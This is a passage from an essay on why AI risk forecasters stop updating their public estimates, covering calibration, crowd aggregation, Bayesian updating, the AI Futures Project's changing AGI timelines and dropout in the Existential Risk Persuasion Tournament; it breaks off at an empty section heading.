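# Why forecasters stop updating publicly and what it costs the AI risk debate

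## Public forecasts and the ways they stop changing

Researchers, company executives and professional forecasters publish estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability and how likely it is to do great harm. Most readers see these estimates in summaries, such as a survey median or a line on a chart. These summaries present every number as someone's current opinion, which it may not be. The person who gave the estimate may have stopped participating, forgotten it, or changed their mind and told only friends. They may also still be defending it against evidence they once said would move them. These cases look much alike from outside, but each needs a different correction. Telling them apart takes a few ideas from the study of forecasting.

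### Probabilities, dates and milestones

A probability forecast puts a number on an event that people can later check, such as "30% that this happens by the end of 2030". An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and is best given as a probability for each date. When someone gives a single year instead, they usually mean the median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A single year hides the spread, so AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, recommends quoting at least two dates with their probabilities. Its *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* gives the example of a 20% chance by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103, that automating all tasks or occupations becomes feasible. The 55-year spread between those dates is a large part of the researchers' forecast.

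The wording of a milestone can shift a forecast by decades. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers about two milestones that sound nearly the same. AI Impacts computed a combined forecast of a 50% chance that machines would outdo human workers at every task by 2047. The researchers gave only a 20% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2079, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the gap is hard to defend. Perhaps respondents pictured a few jobs, like the priesthood, that people would keep for humans, or perhaps they didn't consider the questions carefully. A reader who saw the first figure one year and the second the next would wrongly conclude that researchers had greatly changed their minds.

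The term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) has the same problem. The best-known public question on it requires general robotic abilities, as 80,000 Hours points out, but not the ability to work independently over long periods. An AI system could meet that definition and still be unable to do most remote office jobs. Forecast dates depend on the milestone even within one survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2030 but did not expect AGI until 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

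### Calibration and accuracy

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, says in *Less Noise, More Truth* that the events it rates at 70% happen roughly 70% of the time. Calibration applies only to a set of forecasts, so a single forecast can't be calibrated or uncalibrated.

Good calibration alone is easy to achieve. If half of 100 questions turn out yes, a forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which outcomes are more likely. A second forecaster answers 90% on 50 of the questions, 45 of which turn out yes, and 10% on the other 50, 5 of which turn out yes. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but far more useful, because the answers distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

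The Brier score captures the difference. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Over those 100 questions, the first forecaster averages 0.25 and the second 0.09. For comparison, Metaculus' *FAQ* gives 0.108 for the platform's crowd forecast on questions that resolved in 2021. The score also discourages exaggeration, because someone who believes 70% can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.25 by saying 90%.

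A forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known, which for a forecast about 2050 may not be until 2050. Anyone judging AI timelines today therefore has to rely on how the same forecasters did on nearer-term questions.

### Who makes the forecasts

Superforecasters, one of three kinds of forecaster who recur in the AI debate, are generalists with a measured record. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015, gave the name to the most accurate 2% of its volunteers. About 70% of them kept the status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), so luck was not the main reason they earned it. But their questions were about geopolitics and looked at most a few years ahead.

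Domain experts, here mostly AI researchers, know the technology but are not necessarily good at predicting when it will advance. On public platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can sign up, post probabilities and build a score. Users of these platforms don't stake money, as they would on prediction markets such as Polymarket.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This ranking may not reflect differences in judgment, because when nearly every surprise is faster progress than expected, the most bullish group does well regardless of its judgment.

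### Why averaging helps, and when it stops helping

An aggregate combines many forecasts into one, using a mean, a median or a weighted average. Suppose one person guesses that a milestone will arrive in 2028, another guesses 2038, and it arrives in 2032. They are off by four and six years, but their average, 2033, is off by only one, because their errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel. If they had guessed 2038 and 2044, both would have been too late, and the average, 2041, would have been off by nine years, the same as their average error.

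This is because the squared error of an average always equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. In the first pair that is 26 − 25 = 1, and in the second 90 − 9 = 81. Since variance is never negative, the average's squared error can't exceed the average squared error of its members. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, makes the same point and adds that an average can do much better when the guesses fall on both sides of the truth.

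So the guarantee that always holds is weak, and the impressive results require people to bring varied information and reach their views with some independence. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) treats the benefit as beyond dispute when judgments are largely unbiased and independent, but as much less well understood otherwise. Experiments described in *Collective Intelligence in Humans* (2012), a literature review, show that even slight influence between people can narrow their opinions and raise their confidence without changing their accuracy. Metaculus guards against this by temporarily hiding the crowd's forecast when a question opens.

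*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) argues that cancelling errors can't be the general explanation for why crowds do well, because the lopsidedness of a crowd's guesses has no meaningful correlation with the size of its error. This doesn't contradict the identity, but it is a reason not to assume that a large crowd must be accurate.

Averages of probabilities also tend to be too close to 50%. If five people each have a different piece of evidence that alone justifies 70%, the five pieces together justify more than 70%, but the average is still 70%. The Good Judgment Project pushed its averages toward 0% or 100% to compensate, and forecasters still argue about whether that was wise.

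For AI timelines, the most important condition for an accurate crowd forecast is that people don't join or leave the crowd because of what they believe. If they do, the crowd loses errors on one side that would have cancelled errors on the other. Metaculus itself notes that individual biases balance out only if the whole group does not share one. 80,000 Hours suspects that the platform's AGI forecasters are unusually interested in AI to begin with. Recruiting more people like them would make the aggregate steadier but would not reduce any bias they share.

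### Four ways a number goes quiet

Exit is when a forecaster stops taking part. In a hypothetical example from Metaculus, Alex says 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the median is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, the median falls to 50%, and the crowd appears to have grown more doubtful although nobody changed their mind. Metaculus marks a withdrawal with a cross on the chart, but in a repeated survey or an argument among public figures, outside readers may see only that the overall figure has moved or that a familiar name no longer appears.

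A forecast is stale when it is still treated as current although its author has not revisited it. Suppose Dana told a survey in 2023 that some milestone had a 15% chance of happening by 2030, then moved into another field. In December 2026, a table of expert views still includes the 15%, and if the table omits dates, readers can't tell that the forecast is old. Forecasts about AI can become outdated quickly. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey.

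Forecasters sometimes leave a number unchanged because they have reconsidered it and still agree with it. Metaculus, which gives recent forecasts more weight, has a button for this. *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*, from Metaculus, explains that pressing it enters the old value as a new prediction. A date from last week on Dana's 15% would show that Dana still held that view recently, but hardly anyone records reaffirmations outside such platforms.

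Private updating is harder to detect. Emil published a forecast of 10% in 2024. He now tells colleagues privately that he is closer to 35%, but he has never corrected the published figure, perhaps because nobody asked. An outside reader sees an old number that hasn't changed, as with Dana. Unlike Dana, Emil has a better number, and somebody could get it by asking him.

An entrenched forecaster stays in the debate but updates less on the evidence than their own earlier standards require. In 2023 Farah put the chance of a dangerous AI system by 2035 at 5%, and wrote that she would go to at least 20% if AI agents could do a week of skilled programming unaided. Suppose they now can, and Farah publishes a new forecast of 6%, with a long explanation of why programming was never the real test. To an outside reader this looks like the best of the four records, because it is recent, its author is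 still active, and it includes reasons. Readers would notice the problem only if they found what she wrote in 2023. She might still be right, since people do learn that a test was a bad one, but she should explain why she didn't see it at the time.

### How much a sound forecaster should move

Calling Farah entrenched assumes some idea of how a good forecaster's numbers change over time. One rule from probability theory is that your current belief must equal the average of the beliefs you expect to hold later. Someone at 30% who is waiting for important news might think it equally likely to move them to 40% or to 20%. Those average to 30%, so 30% is the right number today. If they were sure the news would move them to 40%, they would have no reason to wait for it. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) gives the intuition that merely contemplating what you might observe provides no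 new information, so it shouldn't change your mind.

A sound forecaster may therefore change their forecast often, but the changes should have no drift that anyone could have predicted. Moving from 30% to 40% does not show that 30% was a mistake. An unchanged forecast does not show stubbornness either, since there may have been no relevant news, or news on both sides may have balanced out.

The rule requires only that the average of the possible future forecasts equal the current one, so a likely small change in one direction can balance an unlikely large change in the other. People often think it also means that the next change must be equally likely to go up or down, which Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who applied the rule to AI risk in 2023, calls a misconception. Questions with deadlines often show the difference. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening within five years and is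 equally likely to happen at any moment until it does. There is a 93% chance that it doesn't happen in the first year, in which case the forecast should fall to about 25% because less time remains. There is a 7% chance that it does happen and the forecast jumps to 100%. The weighted average is still 30%, even though a fall was much more likely than a rise. A forecaster who leaves the forecast at 30% after a year without the event has therefore let it go out of date.

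The rule does limit how far anyone can expect their probability to move. As Carlsmith notes, you should never think it more than 50% likely that your probability will later double. A person who puts AI catastrophe at 1%, but privately suspects that the next few models will probably frighten them into raising that to 5%, is already breaking the rule.

The economists Augenblick and Rabin turned the rule into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019). They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty as the probability times one minus the probability. For a sound forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The 30% forecaster passes. A step of ten points either way is a movement of 0.01, and uncertainty goes from 0.21 to either 0.24 or 0.16, which average 0.20, so the expected fall is also 0.01.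 Among more than three thousand forecasters in a geopolitical tournament, they found about 20% more movement than the theory allows. Those forecasters were being scored on questions that would resolve within months, so the result may not carry over to public figures arguing about 2040. But it is evidence against assuming that forecasters in general are too slow to change.

The test can also detect too much movement from one person's record on a single question, if the swings are large enough, but an outsider needs many forecasts to diagnose too little. *Martingale Score* (2025), a study of language models, shows one way to use them, by checking whether the starting belief predicts the change that follows. For a sound reasoner it shouldn't. If high starting beliefs keep rising and low ones keep falling, the reasoners are treating their own opinions as evidence. Few people in the AI debate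 have published enough dated numbers for this check. For the rest, the usable evidence is whatever they wrote down in advance about what would change their minds.

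## Find out why a forecaster has stopped

The reason a forecaster stopped is a clue to what they believe now. Forecasters who stopped because the work was unpaid probably hold much the same views, on average, as those who carried on, while those who stopped because they had changed their minds and didn't want to say so probably hold different ones.

No study has counted the AI forecasters who have stopped updating publicly or sorted them by reason. The evidence is mostly testimony from people who kept publishing and described the downsides, supplemented by inferences from forecasters' incentives. This leaves a gap, because the people silenced by those downsides are the least likely to have written about them.

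### Unpaid work and late answers

Keeping a forecast current means reviewing one's own old reasons as well as the news, and few organisations pay anyone to do it. Even full-time forecasters fall behind schedule. The AI Futures Project, a small group that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, planned to update its forecasts every quarter in 2026, but its second-quarter update came out on 16 August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the delay to a rush to finish two policy documents and the time it took to change their model. Volunteers have the same work and more reason to drop it, and participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk showed fatigue.

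When forecasters stop updating publicly, the record of their views also becomes less reliable. Eli Lifland, a superforecaster at the AI Futures Project, had a median of 2050 for AGI in July 2022 and 2038 in January 2024. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his past forecasts but none between those dates, and he writes there that he forgets exactly why his median changed. Anyone who quoted his 2050 median in late 2023 was probably quoting a number he no longer held.

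A forecaster who has run out of time tends to stop updating every question at once, including those where their forecasts were doing well. Someone protecting a reputation has more reason to drop the questions where they were doing badly. If a platform keeps public forecast histories, an outsider can check which pattern fits, although a few abandoned questions aren't enough to tell.

Late resolution weakens the incentive further. A forecaster who moves from 30% to 40% on an event that does happen cuts their Brier score from 0.49 to 0.36. If the question is about next spring, they and everyone else will soon see the improvement, but if it is about 2045, nobody will see it for nineteen years. This may lead people to abandon long-range AI forecasts, though that is an inference from the incentives, not a finding. The sign of it is that a forecaster keeps updating forecasts about next year's models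 but not the ones about 2040.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Forecasters may also keep a change of mind private because others will read it as an admission of failure. The AI Futures Project provides the fullest record of what happens when forecasters announce such changes.

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which an AI company automates programming, then its own research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The year in the title was the forecasters' mode, the single most likely year, and their medians were later. This can happen when a distribution has a long tail of later years. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and less in each year after that. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

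The project defines AGI as a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also forecasts two narrower milestones. An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

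The table gives the two main authors' medians for AGI. The figures for April 2026 are approximate because AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports only that both medians moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| When they gave it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
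| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

During 2025, both authors moved their forecasts to later dates. Kokotajlo thought events were running somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland changed his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July, after correcting the project's timelines model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

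A pseudonymous critic who examined the model in detail that summer noticed that the project had changed it without telling anyone. The new version's medians for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, were 2029 and 2030, although it still gave a chance of roughly 25–40% by the end of 2027. Lifland apologised for not announcing the change and said that an announcement was coming. Kokotajlo had not yet reviewed the new version in depth. The critic's larger complaint was that the model had little empirical support and that its growth curve was arbitrary. Another reader concluded that the authors had tuned it to fit their intuitions, and Lifland granted that he had probably done so to some extent without meaning to. The project paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not move the team's median significantly,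 then added that it plausibly would. Nothing here suggests that the project was trying to hide the change, but outsiders can't easily tell an unannounced change from a concealed one.

Announcing a change went no better when the project released a new model in December 2025. Newspapers noticed that the dates had moved, and *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". On 27 January 2026 the project published a correction to coverage in *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*. The project complained that articles had implied the authors were once confident of 2027, and had compared the old mode with new medians or with the new model's output. Several had also attributed the dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, when they came from Lifland's settings. The authors accepted that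 they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently, and changed the website.

Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years since April 2025. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that he had moved it seven years that January, from 2027 to 2034. None of his dated medians is 2034, and by October he had twice moved his median to an earlier date.

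The April 2026 update brought Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main evidence was the time horizon, a measure from the AI-testing organisation METR of the length of software tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months, not every 5.5. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. If the doubling time stays constant at 4 months, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months, because a threefold increase takes 1.6 doublings. The update also included a tentative plan for quarterly updates. On a schedule, the decision to publish doesn't depend on which way the news went.

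In August they reported that little had changed, but they added a method that readers can check by hand. "Uplift" is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 now and would be 20 for an Automated Coder, and that uplift minus one doubled every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. Taking everything into account, Kokotajlo forecast November 2027 and Lifland forecast January 2030. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, chose January 2029.

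In August the AI Futures Project also began basing every forecast on the assumption that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its documentation had implied that its forecasts allowed for political slowdowns, although some of the authors were assuming there would be none. Part of any difference between an April number and an August one may therefore come from this change.

The latest forecast, as of early December 2026, is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November. The forecasters now all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate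 slowdown, and they put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

Within two weeks, other writers had criticized such updates as too late or too fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but thought many people were making up for an earlier failure to update, since the AI companies had been describing this pace for months. He still put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thought people were updating too quickly. He argued that METR had measured the automation of AI research, which did not show whether automated research leads to superintelligence. Tadepalli was retreating from an earlier post in which he had largely endorsed METR's findings.

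People who revise their forecasts in public do face false headlines and criticism from both sides. But the AI Futures Project is poor evidence that this silences anyone, because the group went on to publish more often. Its members are professional forecasters with a blog where they can correct the record. An academic whose one quoted forecast has turned out badly has neither advantage and may well find it easier to say nothing, though this is an inference. An outsider might suspect that a forecaster has gone quiet for this reason if they keep talking about AI but stop giving numbers, especially soon after a forecast fails or a revision draws ridicule.

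### Explaining a miss away

Forecasters who stay in public after a miss can avoid some of the cost by explaining why it wasn't really a miss. The psychologist Philip Tetlock documented the habit in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s to 2003 he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In one part of the study he had experts commit themselves in advance to how far events should move them. They stated how confident they were in their own view of a situation, how likely an outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if the main rival view was right. Bayes' rule then fixes how confident they should be once the outcome is known:

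P(own view | outcome) = P(own) × P(outcome | own) ÷ [P(own) × P(outcome | own) + P(rival) × P(outcome | rival)]

Suppose an expert is 80% confident in their own view, and gives some outcome a 10% chance if that view is right and a 60% chance if the rival's is. If the outcome happens, their confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 40%.

Tetlock went back to the experts after the events. Those whose predictions had failed lowered their confidence by much less than their own earlier answers required, and the ones who explained politics through a single big idea lowered it least. Some said they had been nearly right, because the hardliners' coup in Moscow in 1991 could easily have succeeded. Some said they were right but early. Others blamed an outside shock, or said the conditions for their prediction had never been met. Others said that politics is too unpredictable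 for such tests, that something improbable had happened, or that their error had been the right one to make, because overestimating the Soviet threat was safer than underestimating it.

Any of these explanations can be true, but experts offered them mainly after failures, which showed that they were defences. Hardly anyone whose prediction had come true volunteered that it had nearly been wrong. Tetlock's subjects were political experts who agreed to a second interview, so his results show how people behave when they keep taking part, and they apply to AI forecasting only by analogy.

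The analogy raises an uncomfortable question about the AI Futures Project, because its grading of its own scenario sounds a lot like "right but early". Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, concluded that progress on their quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. But they put a number on the delay, and that number implies new dates that can also turn out wrong. At 65% of the pace, the scenario's run from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Averaging over individual predictions would have given them 75% in February, but they thought the lower figure was the better guide. In August they also listed outright misses, including a predicted Chinese government takeover of the country's AI projects that had not happened.

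In October 2026, Todd also publicly graded his own forecasts and found that his March 2025 projections of capabilities at the end of 2026 were too low. This was a real admission, but a fairly comfortable one, because critics had accused him of falling for company hype and he had erred in the other direction.

### Employers and private clients

A company may forbid its staff to speculate about its technology, or may make them cautious about doing so. The best evidence is a single case, that of Kokotajlo, who published a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021 and promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond. OpenAI then hired him. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he was limited in what he could say publicly while he worked there, and the sequel did not appear until he had left. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is a friendly source.

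Kokotajlo still gave a number in those years. His median was 2027 in November 2023 and again in February 2024. But he no longer published a long, checkable account of how he expected events to unfold. So an employer's restrictions can leave readers with a forecast that looks current but without the detail they need to judge it.

Private sales of forecasts are harder to document. A client may want a forecast because competitors don't have it, and the forecaster then has a reason to stop updating the public version. This is an inference, because such contracts rarely become public. Unpublished estimates do circulate, however. In August, Kokotajlo based part of his forecast on a private estimate by another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, that AI was making research labour at AI companies 1.7 times as productive.

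An outsider can compare the date of a forecaster's last detailed forecast with their job history. They can also ask whether the forecaster is free to publish, because people who can't reveal a forecast can often say that they can't.

### The view that timelines no longer matter

Some people lose interest in timelines because they think the date AGI arrives makes no difference to what anyone should do. Campaigners for a pause in AI development argued this in 2025. They said the risk had been too high and too close for years, so it was time to work on solutions. They thought a sound plan should work across a wide range of dates, and that a plan that changes with every new model was too fragile to begin with. They also thought timelines were doing harm, because people were treating the median forecast as a deadline and dropping projects that would peak in 2029 for quicker, worse ones. The campaigners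 said these people were ignoring the good a project does before it peaks and the even chance that AGI arrives after the median. They thought people kept discussing dates because it felt like a game with a right answer.

The argument is sound for some decisions. News is useful to a decision only if it could change the choice. Suppose a foundation would spend its money now if the chance of AGI by 2030 were above 30%, and would otherwise save it. A move from 45% to 55% would not affect its choice, but a move from 25% to 35% would lead it to spend instead of save. Whether an update matters therefore depends on the decision's threshold, which varies from person to person.

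Several replies were, in effect, examples of decisions that a small change in the forecast could alter. Someone building political relationships needs to know whether the crucial choices will fall to the present US administration or the next. A student deciding on a doctorate has a similar problem, as does a safety researcher who wonders whether the systems that matter will resemble today's. Even a campaign for a pause has to decide how fast to spend its money and its volunteers' energy, which depends on when alarming incidents are likely to come. Other replies were that forecasts had drawn in officials who would otherwise have ignored the subject, and that the disagreement was large, since some well-informed forecasters expected no explosive economic growth for thirty years or more.

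The most defensible position seems to be a middle one, that the difference between two, five and twenty years matters to many plans, while finer differences mostly don't and are beyond what the evidence can support. By that standard, readers of the AI Futures Project's August update didn't need an argument over why Kokotajlo's estimated probability of a TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. The rise in November to between 35% and 65% could be large enough to change the plans of a foundation or a student, though not those of someone who was already campaigning full-time for a pause.

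The campaigners' case is evidence that some people hold this view, but we can't infer from it how many have stopped forecasting for this reason. If many have, they may not be typical. The view should appeal most to people so sure that AGI is near or far off that no likely update would change their plans. If people at both extremes stopped forecasting, the remaining forecasters would appear to agree more than the field does. This reason for stopping is the easiest to recognise, because people who hold the view usually say so when asked for a date.

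### Nothing new to say

Silence can also mean that nothing has changed. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, and readers can tell that he still held that view because he restated it several times in between. The passage of time alone gave him little reason to change it. If he had given AGI a 10% chance of arriving during those two years, its failure to arrive would have moved his median only to the date by which he had previously thought it 55% likely.

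A post that only reaffirms an earlier forecast is dull, and nobody is waiting for it. The August 2026 update was nearly one of these, but three months later it let readers see how badly METR's report had surprised the authors. Without it, readers would have had only April's numbers for comparison, and could not have told how much of the change came from the summer and how much from the report.

The most charitable explanation for an old forecast is that the forecaster's view hasn't changed, so that explanation needs the most checking. Forecasters who still hold the old estimate can usually confirm it in one line when asked. If they qualify it instead, or would rather not be quoted, their estimate has probably changed.

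## Count who left and who stopped trying

Besides why forecasters stop, we need to know how many have stopped and how far their absence could move the widely quoted forecasts. Dropouts are easier to count in a tournament, where the organisers keep a list of participants, than in an open debate, where nobody does. The fullest case on AI risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. People still quote its forecasts, although about half of its experts seem to have dropped out.

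### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a study with 169 participants to find out whether people who disagreed about the risk of human extinction could persuade one another. The Institute counts 89 of them as superforecasters and 80 as experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, instead reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts included 32 AI specialists, and the rest worked on nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate change or long-run risks in general.

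Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. Next the Institute merged superforecaster teams with expert teams and asked for another revision. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. They had to explain their numbers at every stage and wrote more than five million words, according to Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director (interviewed in Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

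Paying for accuracy was difficult because some questions would not resolve until 2100. For questions resolving by 2024 or 2030, the Institute set money aside for accuracy bonuses. For later dates it used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and they scored better the closer those predictions came. Karger and his colleagues tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions. People rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as people rewarded for being right, and both groups did better than people with no such reward. The XPT also gave cash prizes for the explanations and comments that teammates found most useful.

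The organisers expected trouble with motivation. Three months before the start, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments fit this subject badly, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

### What four months of argument changed

These are the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction, which the question defined as a population below 5,000.

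| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, first private answer | 0.5% | 6% |
| By 2100, end of tournament | 0.38% | 3% |
| By 2050, end of tournament | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| By 2030, end of tournament | 0.0001% | 0.02% |

The AI experts' first answer of 6% is easy to confuse with the experts' final median for extinction from any cause, which was also 6% in the same tournament.

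Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had materially moved the other. The two sides did remain far apart, with the AI experts' median starting at 12 times the superforecasters' and ending at about 8 times. But the table also shows that the experts' median halved, which seems to contradict the conclusion, and that the gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. The superforecasters' median also fell, away from the experts' starting position, so if either side persuaded the other on this question, the superforecasters persuaded the experts.

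Karger doesn't put much weight on the halving either. It is statistically significant by the usual test only if the forecasts are treated as independent, and the forecasters had been reading each other's arguments for months. He also thinks news during the tournament could have reassured some experts. The Institute couldn't measure convergence on the shorter-run questions because too few people had given an early answer to compare with their final one.

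### How many left

In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader of the Institute's report put the dropout rate at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Karger didn't confirm those percentages, but he told Rodriguez and Harris that many more experts than superforecasters had dropped out, and that this was a big problem for measuring how beliefs changed.

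The percentages are hard to interpret. If they refer to the 169 participants, then 17 superforecasters and 41 experts left, and 72 superforecasters and 39 experts remained. But the final extinction median for superforecasters is based on 88 answers, and the one for AI experts is based on 29 of a possible 32. Either the final medians include the last answers of people who had already left, or the percentages refer to a larger group that started before the count settled at 169.

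In the first case, some of the "end of tournament" forecasts were made at an earlier stage, which would make both sides look more stubborn than they were. In the second, the medians exclude the people who left. A dropout rate is therefore of little use without the number it is a percentage of, and panel organisers should publish how many people gave a fresh answer to each question at each stage.

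Karger worries less about the medians. People who stayed hardly changed their minds, and he thinks most of those who left wouldn't have changed theirs much either, so the final medians should be close to what the full group would have given. His claim about those who left is a guess, although he had followed the discussions as they happened.

### The people who stayed but did less

A forecaster can also stay on the list but stop trying. Several participants described this in the comments under the Institute's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics. Teammates often took more than a week to give feedback, and by then this participant had forgotten the subject and had to rely on old notes. Many of the teammates' own notes looked hastily written, and the participant never formed a real connection with the team, a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames.

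Another participant thought that fading effort helped prevent agreement. The organisers had required people to post in the forum when the first teams formed, but by the time superforecasters and experts met, participants had been working for months and no longer had to post. So the stage that mattered most for persuasion came when people were most tired and had the fewest obligations. A third participant thought that the persuasion phase, which lasted nearly three months, covered far too many questions and that most of the useful discussion was over within a couple of weeks.

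These recollections come from a few people who cared enough to comment afterwards, so we can't tell from them how common the problem was. Karger, who read the exchanges as they came in, thought some were excellent, while others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He also said that experts in the XPT did more work than those in earlier studies of these risks. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the tournament's forecasts, reports that the typical participant spent dozens of hours on it.

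Organisers could measure fading effort from their own logs. They could track the share of forecasts that people revised at each stage, the length of the explanations, and how many people opened a teammate's argument before answering. They could also count impossible answers. One participant remembered teammates who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. A rise in such errors from one stage to the next would be good evidence that people had stopped thinking about the questions, even if the number of forecasts held steady.

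### Why the two sides didn't converge

Dropout and fatigue probably made agreement less likely, since fewer experts were left to make their case and fewer people were reading it. But if that were the main reason experts still disagreed, I would expect the most active participants to have converged, and they didn't.

 

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that even among them, few changed their minds, despite the prizes for persuasion. Its 2023 follow-up, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. They engaged far more closely, but their views also converged little. The participant who blamed fading effort agreed that other causes were stronger.

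One of those may be loyalty. People spent weeks in a team of their own kind before they met the other side, and the same participant wondered whether this had made them tribal and stubborn. The format may have added to this, because participants argued in comment threads, often days apart, and nobody steered a pair who disagreed towards the point that divided them. Karger said that next time he would ask fewer questions and structure the debate more.

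Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. They find the stalemate puzzling if participants weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but much less so if participants looked for confirmation of what they already thought, and did so more freely when no result could embarrass them for decades. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. This pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if these people sincerely believed that the danger will come late and suddenly. It also does little to explain why the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts.

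*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) described the lack of convergence without settling on a cause. The evidence since then doesn't single one out either, but it does make fatigue unlikely to be the main cause.

### How far missing people can move a median

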